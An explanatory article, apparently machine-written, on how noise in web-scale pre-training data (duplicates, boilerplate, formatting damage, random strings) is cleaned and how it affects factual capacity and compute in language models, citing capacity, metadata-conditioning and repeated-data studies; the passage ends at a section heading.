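# Noise in Web-Scale Pre-Training Data and Its Effect on What Language Models Learn and Retain

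## What counts as noise in a web corpus, and how much survives cleaning

Large language models acquire most of their abilities from text that developers collect from the public web. Much of that text contains little worth learning and is usually called noise. Websites copy one another, pages on the same site tend to repeat the same menu and copyright line, and the software that converts web pages to plain text damages some of them. Developers clean their collections before training, but some noise always gets through, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

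### From web page to training data

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it takes most of the computing needed to build one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, states that developing the base model took over 90% of the computing. The developers split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the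 average loss on that batch.

That average gives every token equal weight, so a token in a cookie notice counts as much as one in a chemistry lesson. Both also take the same amount of computing to process.

Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that dates back to 2007. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) puts that month's snapshot at 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB uncompressed. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The crawler had visited the other two thirds or so before, and these repeat visits cause much of the duplication in web corpora.

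Three steps turn the archive into a corpus. The first, extraction, reduces each page's HTML to plain text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it kept too much boilerplate, such as menus. For FineWeb, the English corpus they built at Hugging Face, they ran the program trafilatura on the raw HTML instead. Among other corpora, DCLM uses resiliparse and Nemotron-CC uses jusText, as Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. All three programs use rules based on features such as HTML tags, the length of a text block and the number of links in it.

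Filtering then discards whole pages. The FineWeb filters drop pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a classifier does not recognise as English, and pages that look like lists or menus, such as those where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The remaining step, deduplication, removes copies. It cut FineWeb from the 36 trillion tokens left by the basic filters to 20 trillion, and a further round of filters cut it to 15 trillion. For Olmo 3, filters alone cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

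### Four kinds of noise

Duplicated documents are the largest kind of noise by volume. Suppose a town council posts a notice that a bridge has reopened. A local paper and three news aggregators reprint it, and the crawler returns to the council's page every few months. The corpus then holds a dozen copies of the notice with slightly different headers. Duplicates can make up most of a corpus. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites from repeated crawls, had 786 million documents after extraction, and exact matching alone cut them by 86%, to 111 million distinct texts.

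Boilerplate repeats across pages that otherwise differ. A hypothetical recipe site might end each of its 4,000 pages with "Home | Recipes | Log in | © 2021 Hillside Kitchen. All rights reserved." Extraction tools exist largely to remove such lines, but they miss some. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that menus, calls to action and social media counters remained after extraction with trafilatura. Its line-by-line rules delete lines that hold a single word, delete counters such as "3 likes", and trim "Read more..." from the end of short lines.

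Formatting errors are damage to text that was fine on the original page. "Café Mira opens at 9" may become `CafÃ© Mira&nbsp;opens at 9<br>`, with a wrongly decoded letter and two remnants of HTML. A poem may lose its line breaks. A weather table can collapse into "Station Low High Arden 4 11 Birk 9", where a cell is missing and the reader can't tell whether 9 was Birk's low or its high. Text extraction routinely damages tables. Li and colleagues observed that jusText generally drops them, resiliparse sometimes merges columns and trafilatura can lose the contents of cells. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels leftover HTML as one category of damage and broken formulas, encoding errors and badly parsed tables as another, while *propella-1* (2026) reserves its lowest grade of content integrity for text that such faults have made unreadable.

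Simple rules for repairing extracted text can introduce new errors. *Leveraging Web-Crawled Data for High-Quality Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes fractions that extraction had split over two lines, so that 1/2 became a 1 above a 2. A rule that turns any two stacked numbers into a fraction will repair these but corrupt pages where the numbers are separate.

The fourth kind of noise is random strings, such as hashes, session codes and tracking identifiers. An invented example is "build 7f3a9c1e04b8d265". Each character of a hexadecimal hash has sixteen equally likely values, so the best possible prediction has an average loss of ln 16, or 2.77 nats, per character. A model can't lower this loss by learning from other text, only by memorizing the string. A copyright line is different because any model can complete it after enough repetitions.

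Pages that have already passed the filters still contain noise. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents. After they removed dubious labels, 14% of the lines counted as low quality. Formatting and style errors made up 4.00% of all lines, promotional text 2.23%, navigation 1.01% and legal notices 0.91%. Two human annotators agreed with the labels fairly well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on clean versus not clean, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

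The 14% figure probably overestimates noise. It includes bibliographic references (2.67%), which many developers would want to keep. It is also a share of lines, so a one-word menu item counts as much as a paragraph. None of the study's categories isolates random strings.

### How software finds copies

Identical documents are easy to find. A hash function turns any text into a number that is always the same for the same text, so a program can hash every document and keep only one of those that share a number. Changing a single character changes the number, so the reprinted bridge notice, with its different header, would survive.

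MinHash, the standard tool for finding near-copies, compares documents by their overlapping runs of words, usually runs of five. For example, the sentence "The old bridge over the river Tamsel reopened to traffic on Monday" has twelve words and therefore eight five-word runs, or 5-grams, from "the old bridge over the" and "old bridge over the river" through "reopened to traffic on Monday". If a second version ends in "Tuesday", only its last 5-gram differs, so the two sentences share seven of their nine distinct 5-grams. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of shared 5-grams divided by the number of distinct ones, which is 7/9, or 0.78. With a threshold of 0.7, the sentences count as duplicates.

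If "river" changes to "canal" and "Monday" stays the same, the overlap falls to 3/13, or 0.23, because five of the eight 5-grams contain "river" and only three survive. A one-word change has a larger effect on a short text. In a text of 100 words, the same change would leave an overlap of about 0.90.

Computing this overlap for every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so MinHash estimates it from a short list of numbers per document. The program applies a hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The Monday and Tuesday sentences have nine distinct 5-grams between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two sentences have the same minimum exactly when that 5-gram is one of the seven they share, so the probability of a match is 7/9, which is their Jaccard overlap. The program repeats this with a hundred or so different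 hash functions, and the share of minimums that match estimates the overlap.

To avoid comparing even the short lists pair by pair, the program sorts them into groups. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8, and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one bucket. For documents with overlap s, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at an overlap of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The Monday and Tuesday sentences would match about 87% of the time, and the Monday and canal sentences about once in 9,000. Because the chance of a match rises gradually with overlap, the program misses a fair number of genuine near-copies. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions, which makes the chance rise more sharply but takes much more computation.

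The program then groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. Pipelines differ mostly in how they double-check the matches. The Olmo 3 team computed the true overlap for every pair inside a cluster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes following MinHash with a count of the token insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two documents. The Beam team skipped this check for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters, and accepted some wrong deletions for speed.

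These methods keep or delete whole documents, so they can't remove boilerplate from within a page. If two pages of the recipe site each have 500 words of their own and the same 60-word footer, they share 56 of their 1,056 distinct 5-grams, an overlap of 0.05. Both pages are rightly kept, but the footer remains on them and on the other 3,998 pages. Two pages of equal length must share more than 82% of their 5-grams to reach an overlap of 0.7. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* that lowering the threshold would delete pages with plenty of unique text. Some unique text is already deleted at 0.7. If two product pages share 400 words of template and have 30 words each of their own, their overlap is 0.87, and one of them is deleted along with its 30 words.

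Finding the footer requires subdocument deduplication, which looks for repeated passages inside pages. Exact-substring matching finds them with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the characters that follow it, so repeated passages end up side by side wherever they begin and end. The Olmo 3 team removed repeated runs of 500 bytes or more this way, keeping at least one copy of each. A 60-word footer is around 360 bytes, so on its own it would be too short to be removed.

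Building a suffix array for a whole web corpus also takes too much computation, so developers split the corpus into shards and index each one separately, which leaves duplicates in different shards undetected. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect on pipelines that delete every copy that shares a shard with another. If C copies are scattered at random across N shards, each copy survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With 50 shards, an average of 98% of copies survive for a passage that occurs twice, 68% for one that occurs 20 times, and 2% for one that occurs 200 times.

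Line hashing splits every page at line breaks or sentence ends, hashes the pieces and counts each hash across the entire corpus. Developers can then delete pieces based on how often they occur. *PLLuM* (2025), which introduces a family of Polish models, uses this method as a last pass against boilerplate, after exact hashing and MinHash with a default threshold of 0.7. Line hashing misses repeated passages that don't fill a whole piece, such as a notice in the middle of a longer line. Wang and colleagues replace numbers with a placeholder before hashing, so that "© 2019" and "© 2021" are counted together.

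### What is left

Wang and colleagues at Tencent used line hashing to measure the duplicate text that remains after document-level deduplication. They began with FineWeb-Edu, the 6.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. MinHash deduplication over the whole corpus, with 5-grams and a threshold of 0.7, reduced it to 1.01 trillion tokens, or 16% of the original.

That is a surprisingly large cut for a corpus that had already gone through MinHash once. The likely reason is that Penedo and colleagues had deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page that the crawler fetched in twenty snapshots could appear in FineWeb twenty times. They chose to do this because deduplicating all 96 snapshots together would have left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and models trained on the larger set scored better. The proportion removed is similar across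 projects, at about 80% by that comparison, 84% in the Tencent study, 86% of documents in *RefinedGAW*, and 75% of documents in *Olmo 3*.

The starting size is less certain than the size of the cut. Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page lists 1.3 trillion tokens for the standard release and 5.4 trillion for a looser one that includes pages with lower educational scores. Wang and colleagues do not state which they used. Their figure of 6.28 trillion is much closer to the looser release, and a different tokeniser or later snapshots could explain the remaining difference.

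They then split the deduplicated text into lines, and separately into sentences, and counted how often each piece occurred in the whole corpus. The shares below are measured by text length, so a long line counts for more than a short one. The row for 5 to 20 copies is the remainder.

| Copies of the piece in the corpus | Share of text, by line | Share of text, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
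| 2 to 4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

After a step that removed 84% of the tokens, nearly half of the remaining lines still had at least one exact duplicate elsewhere. Not all of these duplicates are noise. When the researchers read samples from each frequency band, the frequent repeats were mostly page templates, navigation, copyright and licence statements, advertisements and automatic messages. The rare ones were more varied and often looked like ordinary writing, such as paragraphs that someone had quoted or reposted, or passages shared by two versions of a document. Long repeats tended to be whole templates or disclaimers, while short ones were often just titles and stock phrases. The researchers judged the samples by eye and did not tally them, so these are tendencies that can't be given as percentages.

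On that reading, the 11.1% is mostly boilerplate and the 21.8% is mostly not, but the makeup of the band between them is unknown. The 54.2% also contains some noise, such as hashes and mangled tables, which occur only once, so methods that look for copies miss them.

How much more a developer can remove depends on the method. Sharded exact-substring matching cut the 1.01 trillion tokens to 937 billion. Keeping exactly one copy of every repeated piece cut them to 800 billion, a reduction of about a fifth. The Tencent team's own rule, which keeps more copies of short or rare repeats, left 905 billion, and models trained on that version scored about one point higher on average than models trained on the original corpus. In *Olmo 3*, the substring step removed 14% of the text bytes left after document-level deduplication.

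So a carefully cleaned corpus may still be a tenth boilerplate, plus an unknown amount of broken and random text. Whether this matters depends on whether a model that has to predict footers and hashes stores fewer facts, how much of the computing used on repeated text is wasted, and whether bad text can make the loss jump during training or stop it from coming down again.

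## The case that noise uses up a model's capacity for facts

The claim that noise reduces a model's factual knowledge rests largely on one experiment. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of fact a model of a given size can hold, then measured it again after mixing the facts with junk. In the worst case, the models held a twentieth as much. The result depends heavily on the kind of junk, and another kind did no harm.

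### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li used invented facts because real ones are hard to count. Nobody knows how many facts a web corpus contains or how often each one appears, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a count. Meta's LLaMA-70B scored 63.6% on one test of world knowledge and LLaMA-7B scored 48.9%, but that doesn't mean the larger model, with ten times the parameters, holds only 1.3 times the knowledge.

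Allen-Zhu and Li define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Marta Ines Kowal, university, Leiden). A program generates a population, picking each person's name from 160 million possible combinations and assigning a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. It then generates a six-sentence biography of each person. Each attribute has 50 template sentences, and the program shuffles the sentence order, so a person who appears a thousand times in training is almost never described in the same words twice. Each appearance counts as one exposure to that person's facts. A single pass over the data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States a thousand times.

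The program draws the values at random, so the information in them is easy to calculate. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and specifying a birth date from 200 years of 336 days takes 16 bits. The working city takes none, because it follows from the employer. All the attributes together, including a pronoun, come to 47.6 bits per person. Recording which of the 160 million possible names belong to the million people adds log₂(160 million / 1 million), or 7.3 bits each, for a total of about 55 bits per person. The bit complexity of a dataset is the smallest number of bits that could record all of it, which in this case is about 55 million.

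The next step is to estimate how much of this a trained model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li divide the stored bits by the number of parameters to get the capacity ratio:

R = N × [log₂(N₀ / eᵃ) + log₂(S₀ / eᵇ)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the 212 trillion possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The model's average loss is a on a person's full name and b on all of a person's attribute values. Both losses are summed over tokens and measured in nats.

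A perfect model has b = 0. Its name loss is ln N, because nobody could predict which of the N people the next biography will describe. An imperfect model can get partial credit. If it gives all 300 universities an equal chance for Marta, its loss on that value is ln 300, or 8.2 bits, and it gets no credit. If it gives ten universities an equal chance and rules out the rest, its loss is 3.3 bits and it gets credit for the other 4.9. The usual average loss over all tokens would hide these differences, since most of the tokens in a biography are template words that any model soon learns.

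The top half of the formula is also a lower bound on the size of the model. If W is the set of all values that the parameters could take together, then, leaving out small terms,

log₂|W| ≥ N log₂(N₀ / eᵃ) + N log₂(S₀ / eᵇ).

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the data is equally likely to be any of 2ᴮ datasets, and the model can reproduce whichever one it was trained on. Each dataset must then produce different parameters, so the model needs at least 2ᴮ possible parameter settings. A model with P parameters of 8 bits each has 2⁸ᴾ settings, so its capacity ratio can't exceed 8. The bound applies to an average over random datasets, because a programmer could write any one fixed dataset into a model's code without using any trainable parameters.

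### Two bits per parameter

The main experiments used the GPT-2 architecture with a newer method of encoding word positions. Models ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and populations from 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1000 exposures, the peak ratio was always between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Any model that needed to store 1.8 bits per parameter or less learned its dataset almost perfectly. After 100 exposures, the peak was only about 1 bit per parameter.

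At 1000 exposures, the ratio was about the same for the LLaMA and Mistral architectures and for a version of GPT-2 with no feed-forward layers. Many researchers think models store facts in those layers. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not change the ratio, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

The models could also use the facts they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people ("What is the birthday of ...?"), they could answer the same questions about the other half. Only models right at the capacity limit were less accurate than in plain recall, by a factor of 1.2.

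Other measurements support a limit but give different values for it. A replication attempt in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reached about 1.6 bits per parameter. Experiments with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78 or 0.83, depending on how the fit treated the intercept. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the published range at 2 to 4 bits. The upper part of that range comes from an estimate of 3.6 for GPT-style models, which counts all memorised data, not just facts.

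The same line of work offers some independent support for the worry about noise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total amount a model memorised stayed constant as the dataset grew, so each item got a smaller share. Memory is therefore a fixed capacity, and every extra distinct item in the corpus could use some of it. But in the text experiments, models memorised less about individual samples once the datasets were large enough, which the paper explains as models replacing such details with patterns that generalise.

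### Adding junk

In the junk experiment, one eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of useful people, and the rest from biographies of a separate population of 100 million. The junk biographies were as fluent and well formatted as the useful ones, and differed only in how often each person appeared. With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures of each, there are 20 million useful biographies and 140 million junk ones, so each junk person appears 1.4 times on average. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.) The facts about the junk population amount to about 4.8 billion bits, nearly five times what a model of 500 million parameters can hold at 2 bits per parameter.

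Allen-Zhu and Li then computed the capacity ratio for the useful people alone. They compared every run with a clean one, in which the model saw the useful people 100 times and no junk. The last column below converts the results to bits per parameter, assuming the clean run is exactly 1 bit per parameter.

| Exposures per useful person | Junk share of tokens | Loss against the clean 100-exposure run | Approximate bits per parameter |
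|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none | 1 |
| 100 | 7/8 | up to 20-fold | 0.05 |
| 300 | 7/8 | 3-fold | 0.33 |
| 600 | 7/8 | 1.5-fold | 0.67 |
| 1000 | 7/8 | 1.3-fold | 0.77 |

The comparison understates the loss in the longer runs. A model trained with 1000 exposures and no junk stores 2 bits per parameter, so at equal exposures the junk still reduces capacity by a factor of about 2.6. The run with 1000 exposures and junk also takes 80 times as much training as the clean run with 100 exposures. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the losses, because Allen-Zhu and Li searched more widely for good learning rates in the runs that did badly than in those that did well.

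For example, storing 55 bits about each of a million people takes 55 million bits. A model needs about 27 million parameters to do this at 2 bits per parameter, and 55 million at 1 bit. A 20-fold loss from 1 bit would raise the requirement to about 1.1 billion parameters, more than any model in the study had. Nobody trained these particular models, and the 20-fold loss is the worst case, so 1.1 billion is closer to a ceiling than to a typical result.

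The phrase "uses up capacity" fits this result only loosely. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the models learned a negligible amount about the junk people, so the junk was not taking the place of useful facts in the parameters. They describe the effect as slower learning, which fits the table, where most of the loss disappears with more exposures. A plausible mechanism is that training on each junk biography adjusts the parameters to fit a person who will rarely reappear, which partly undoes what the model had learned about the useful facts, and that enough further exposures to those facts make up for this.

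Another result in the paper looks more like real competition for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li had LLaMA 2 write 40 versions of each biography, and it added irrelevant details, usually different ones each time. The capacity ratio was slightly below 2, and they attribute the shortfall to parameters used to store those details.

### Repetitive junk did no harm

The other version of the experiment kept the same proportions but drew the junk from only 1,000 people. With 200,000 useful people, each junk person appeared about 140,000 times. In tests with up to a million useful people, capacity for the useful facts after 100 exposures was the same as with no junk.

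This is because the facts about a thousand people take only about 65,000 bits, which fit in some 32,000 parameters. Once the model has learned them, its loss on the predictable parts of the junk falls close to zero, and the junk biographies stop changing the parameters much. The junk still takes up seven eighths of the training compute, but the comparison doesn't count this because it holds exposures fixed.

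This matters because most web noise is repetitive. The recipe site's footer, which appears on 4,000 pages, is much more like the junk biographies of a thousand people than those of a hundred million. It is even easier to learn, because its wording never changes, while the program reworded the biographies every time. The experiment gives no reason to worry that menus, cookie notices or copyright lines reduce how many facts a model can store.

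By contrast, a random string such as a 16-character hexadecimal hash carries 64 bits, more than all the attributes of one invented person, and may never appear again. Allen-Zhu and Li's example of useless information on the web is the serial number of a random product. Mangled tables probably belong with random strings, since the numbers in them are hard to predict and rarely recur. A news story with a dozen copies falls between the two populations, in a range the experiment did not test.

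The experiment also casts doubt on the value of deduplication for preserving a model's capacity for facts. Deduplication removes text that the model could have learned using little capacity, but leaves behind the hashes and ordinary pages full of obscure facts that appear only once. Those pages are not noise in any usual sense, yet they most closely resemble the harmful junk in the experiment, which consisted of clean biographies of people who rarely appeared again.

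### Marking the useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the damage from the harmful kind of junk by putting one special token in front of every useful biography and leaving the junk unmarked. At 100 exposures, the capacity loss shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, capacity matched that of the clean run with 100 exposures.

The model has to learn what the token means during training. Biographies that begin with it describe people who appear again in the data, so storing their details lowers the loss later on. Biographies without it describe people who almost never reappear. From this difference, the model can learn to make generic guesses about the unmarked people and change its parameters less when it trains on their biographies. Without the token, it has little basis for separating the two groups, since the biographies look alike. On the web, a page's address could serve the same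 purpose, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of every document.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested the suggestion on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document started with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss excluded that line, so the model read the address but never had to predict it. The remaining 10%, called the cooldown, used plain documents so that the model would also work without addresses. Models trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ordinary prompts, against 55.7% for standard training.

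The main test used a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a corpus that a quality classifier had already filtered. With the addresses and the cooldown, the average score on ten benchmarks rose from 55.7% to 56.7%. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the method needed a third less data. The method also improved results at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on two corpora that had been filtered less heavily.

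There are reasons to doubt that the gain reflects a larger capacity for facts. Half of it comes from one benchmark of elementary science questions, OpenBookQA, where the score rose by 5.2 points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the score rose from 36.1% to 36.3%, while the standard model reached 37.1% with the extra 80 billion tokens. Each score comes from 1,000 sampled questions, so a score near 36% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and did not measure stored facts directly.

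Gao and colleagues also tested why the addresses helped. Replacing every domain name with a random string worked exactly as well, at 56.7%. Keeping only the ending, such as "org", gave 56.2%, and short topic labels written by another model gave 56.6%. So the model gains from knowing which documents belong together, whatever the group is called. This fits the biography experiment, where the special token had no meaning either. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The groups may simply help the model organise what it learns, without any judgement of quality, or the model may learn which sources deserve more weight, and only in that case would the addresses be a remedy for noise.

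### Attempts to repeat the result

Two follow-up studies from the Swiss university EPFL reproduced part of this. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Throughout training, they put the full web address before 90% of the documents and left the other 10% without one. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 46.7% to 47.8%, and the model matched the standard one after 60 billion tokens. These gains appeared only when five worked examples came before each test question. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. When they copied the cooldown recipe of Gao and colleagues, they found no gain, which they suggest may be due to differences in data, model and test software.

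Their tags with FineWeb-Edu's own quality score, rounded to one of three levels, did not help. They gave 46.6%, and adding them to the addresses wiped out the benefit of the addresses. If addresses help because they let a model discount bad text, a direct label for quality ought to help too.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested the quality scores again with an extra digit. Averaged over three training runs, the finer scores gave 47.3%, as did free-form topic labels, while addresses gave 47.7%. The baseline is less reliable, because its scores match those in the earlier EPFL paper on every benchmark and so appear to come from the same run. If that run scored low by chance, both studies overstate the gain. FineWeb-Edu is also a weak test of the noise argument, because its classifier has already removed everything below the top three levels, leaving little junk to mark.

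The dependence on worked examples probably arises because a model that learns to read the source from a tag gets less practice at inferring it from the text, and so does badly when the text is too short to identify the source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings from 32 artificial grammars, with or without tags that identified the grammar, and tested them all without tags. After a prompt of 5 symbols, models trained without tags continued the string correctly 81% of the time, and those trained with full tags never did. After 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 83%. Average loss on untagged strings was about the same for both groups.

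Developers have begun to use the method anyway. The Chinese company StepFun pre-trained the 196-billion-parameter model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) on documents preceded by short strings describing their content type, language, domain and source.

### From invented biographies to web pages

The biography experiments are well suited to studying how language models learn facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that no fact in such a dataset follows from any other, so a correct answer has to come from memory, and that small models trained on it store and use knowledge in much the same way as large ones. It is less clear whether the junk resembles web noise, and its quantity certainly doesn't. Junk made up 88% of the tokens in the experiment, whereas Henriksson and colleagues found that 14% of lines in FineWeb were low quality, which is probably an overestimate. The experiment's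 share is closer to that of the raw crawl before filtering, so the 20-fold loss is better evidence of the effect of skipping cleaning altogether than of the effect of the noise that cleaning leaves behind.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) comes closest to real conditions. It describes training models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic biographies mixed into FineWeb-Edu or the Pile, an older text collection. Below a critical share of biographies, the models recalled almost none of them, even after hundreds or thousands of exposures. Above that share, recall rose steeply. Recall had a similar threshold in model size.

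The explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity wherever it lowers the total loss most. An invented example shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose a 70-token biography contains 47.6 bits of facts, which add about 0.47 nats per token to an untrained model's loss. Suppose also that the parameters needed to store the biographies could instead lower the loss on web text by 0.01 nats per token. If biographies make up 1% of the tokens, storing them lowers the average loss by 0.0047 nats and improving on the web text lowers it by 0.0099, so training favors the web text. At 5%, the reductions are 0.024 and 0.0095, so training favors the biographies. The switch comes at about 2%.

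This result supports the capacity view more strongly than the junk experiment does, because the other text is real and displaces facts even after the model has seen them many times. But that text is educational web pages and ordinary prose, so the model stores something useful in place of the facts. The result shows that facts compete with everything else in the corpus, rather than with noise in particular.

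Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They showed that when a dataset holds more facts than a model has room for, accuracy falls below what the model's capacity would allow, and that the loss is worse when a few facts are very common and many are rare. They then used the training loss to select data, limiting the number of facts and evening out their frequencies. A model of 110 million parameters trained on the pruned version of an annotated Wikipedia corpus memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as one trained normally, matching a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full corpus. The discarded text came from Wikipedia and would not usually be called noise.

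Evidence from finished models is indirect. Li asked 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, as one would expect if parameters limit storage. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size did not improve measurably over time, even though data cleaning did. If noise had been using up a large part of models' capacity, newer models ought to know more for their size. Many other things also changed, including the share of code and synthetic text in training, so this only hints that noise used up a modest share.

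*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. The researchers added documents of random strings to a sample of Common Crawl. This made a model of 15 million parameters do worse on clean text, but the gap narrowed as models grew. They see the junk-biography result as consistent with theirs, since the effect of noise depends on model size in both. However, they measured average loss on ordinary text, which can be low even when a model is missing rare facts. Their random strings were also easy to tell from prose, whereas the junk biographies differed from the others only in frequency.

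An experiment to settle the question would plant facts of known frequency in real web text and vary only the noise. Biographies of 100,000 invented people, at about 70 tokens each and 100 exposures per person, would total 700 million tokens, under 1% of a 100-billion-token run like the ones at EPFL. Each run could then fill a tenth of the remaining tokens with one kind of text, such as footers, hashes, broken tables or fluent pages of obscure facts, with ordinary clean pages as the control. Total tokens and exposures to the planted facts would be the same in every run.

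The score would be the capacity ratio for the planted people, measured at several model sizes with repeated runs. It should also include real facts, grouped by how often they occur in the corpus. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) grouped facts this way for models trained on identical data and found that most of the models did equally well on common facts and differed mainly on rare ones, so an overall average would miss much of the effect.

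If the biography results carry over, hashes and obscure pages will lower recall of the planted facts and footers will not, and the gap will shrink when each planted person appears 300 or 1000 times. If making a tenth of the corpus hashes lowers recall by less than the difference between two runs of the same recipe, the capacity argument matters little for corpora that developers have already cleaned.

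## The case that repeated text wastes training compute

Repeated text could waste a developer's compute even if it doesn't make the model lose any facts. The simplest version of this claim is that copies that teach the model nothing new waste compute in proportion to their share of the tokens, so a tenth of the tokens wastes a tenth of the compute. Experiments since 2022 support a stronger version, in which a tenth of the tokens can waste up to a third of the compute. The amount wasted depends on how often each document is repeated, and it peaks somewhere between a few repeats and thousands.

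### The 2022 experiment

The AI company Anthropic ran the first controlled study, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main series, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and 10% came from a small pool of repeated text. They kept the 10% fixed and varied the pool's size, so that the repeats were, for example, 1% of the data shown 10 times, 0.1% shown 100 times or 0.01% shown 1,000 times. They then measured the loss on held-out text.

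The damage was greatest in the middle of that range, at about 100 repeats for a model with 800 million parameters. Although only a tenth of its training tokens were repeated text, the model's loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats.

In more extreme runs, where 90% of the tokens were repeats, the held-out loss fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. When 50% of the tokens were repeats, the loss stayed flat for a long stretch instead of rising. Both patterns appeared as the training loss on the repeated pool approached zero, that is, as the model finished memorising it.

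Hernandez and colleagues explain why training would lead a model to memorise repeated text even when this worsens its predictions on other text. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has zero. If the repeated text is a tenth of the training data and memorising it uses up half the larger model, the average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average loss, so the model ends up with worse predictions on nine tenths of the text and perfect ones on the rest. The model can't memorise a large pool of text that appears only twice. Memorising a tiny pool takes up little of the model, so it does little harm.

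The storage figures from the biography experiments suggest this is about the right size. The worst pool held 100 million tokens. If that text has a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token without memorization, storing it takes about 290 million bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the ratio after 100 exposures, it would occupy 290 million parameters, compared with the equivalent of about 460 million that the model had lost.

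The study also proposes a mechanism inside the model. Attention heads are components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. An induction head works with another head to continue patterns. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Once "Dursley" has appeared in a story, an induction head helps the model complete "Durs" with "ley", even if the name never occurred in training.

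To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated the most damaging number of times, some models copied as badly as clean models a third their size. On ordinary text, the same models matched clean ones that were at most 1.15 times smaller. A direct measure of how well attention heads locate the right earlier token fell by as much as if the model had lost about a third of its parameters. In a small two-layer model, the clean version gave the right token inside "unDursleyish" a probability of 68%, while the version trained on repeats gave it 0.4%.

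Memorising may displace the circuits that handle copying. The evidence is that the two kinds of damage occur together. The researchers examined a two-layer model to see whether its induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear answer.

### Measuring the damage in compute

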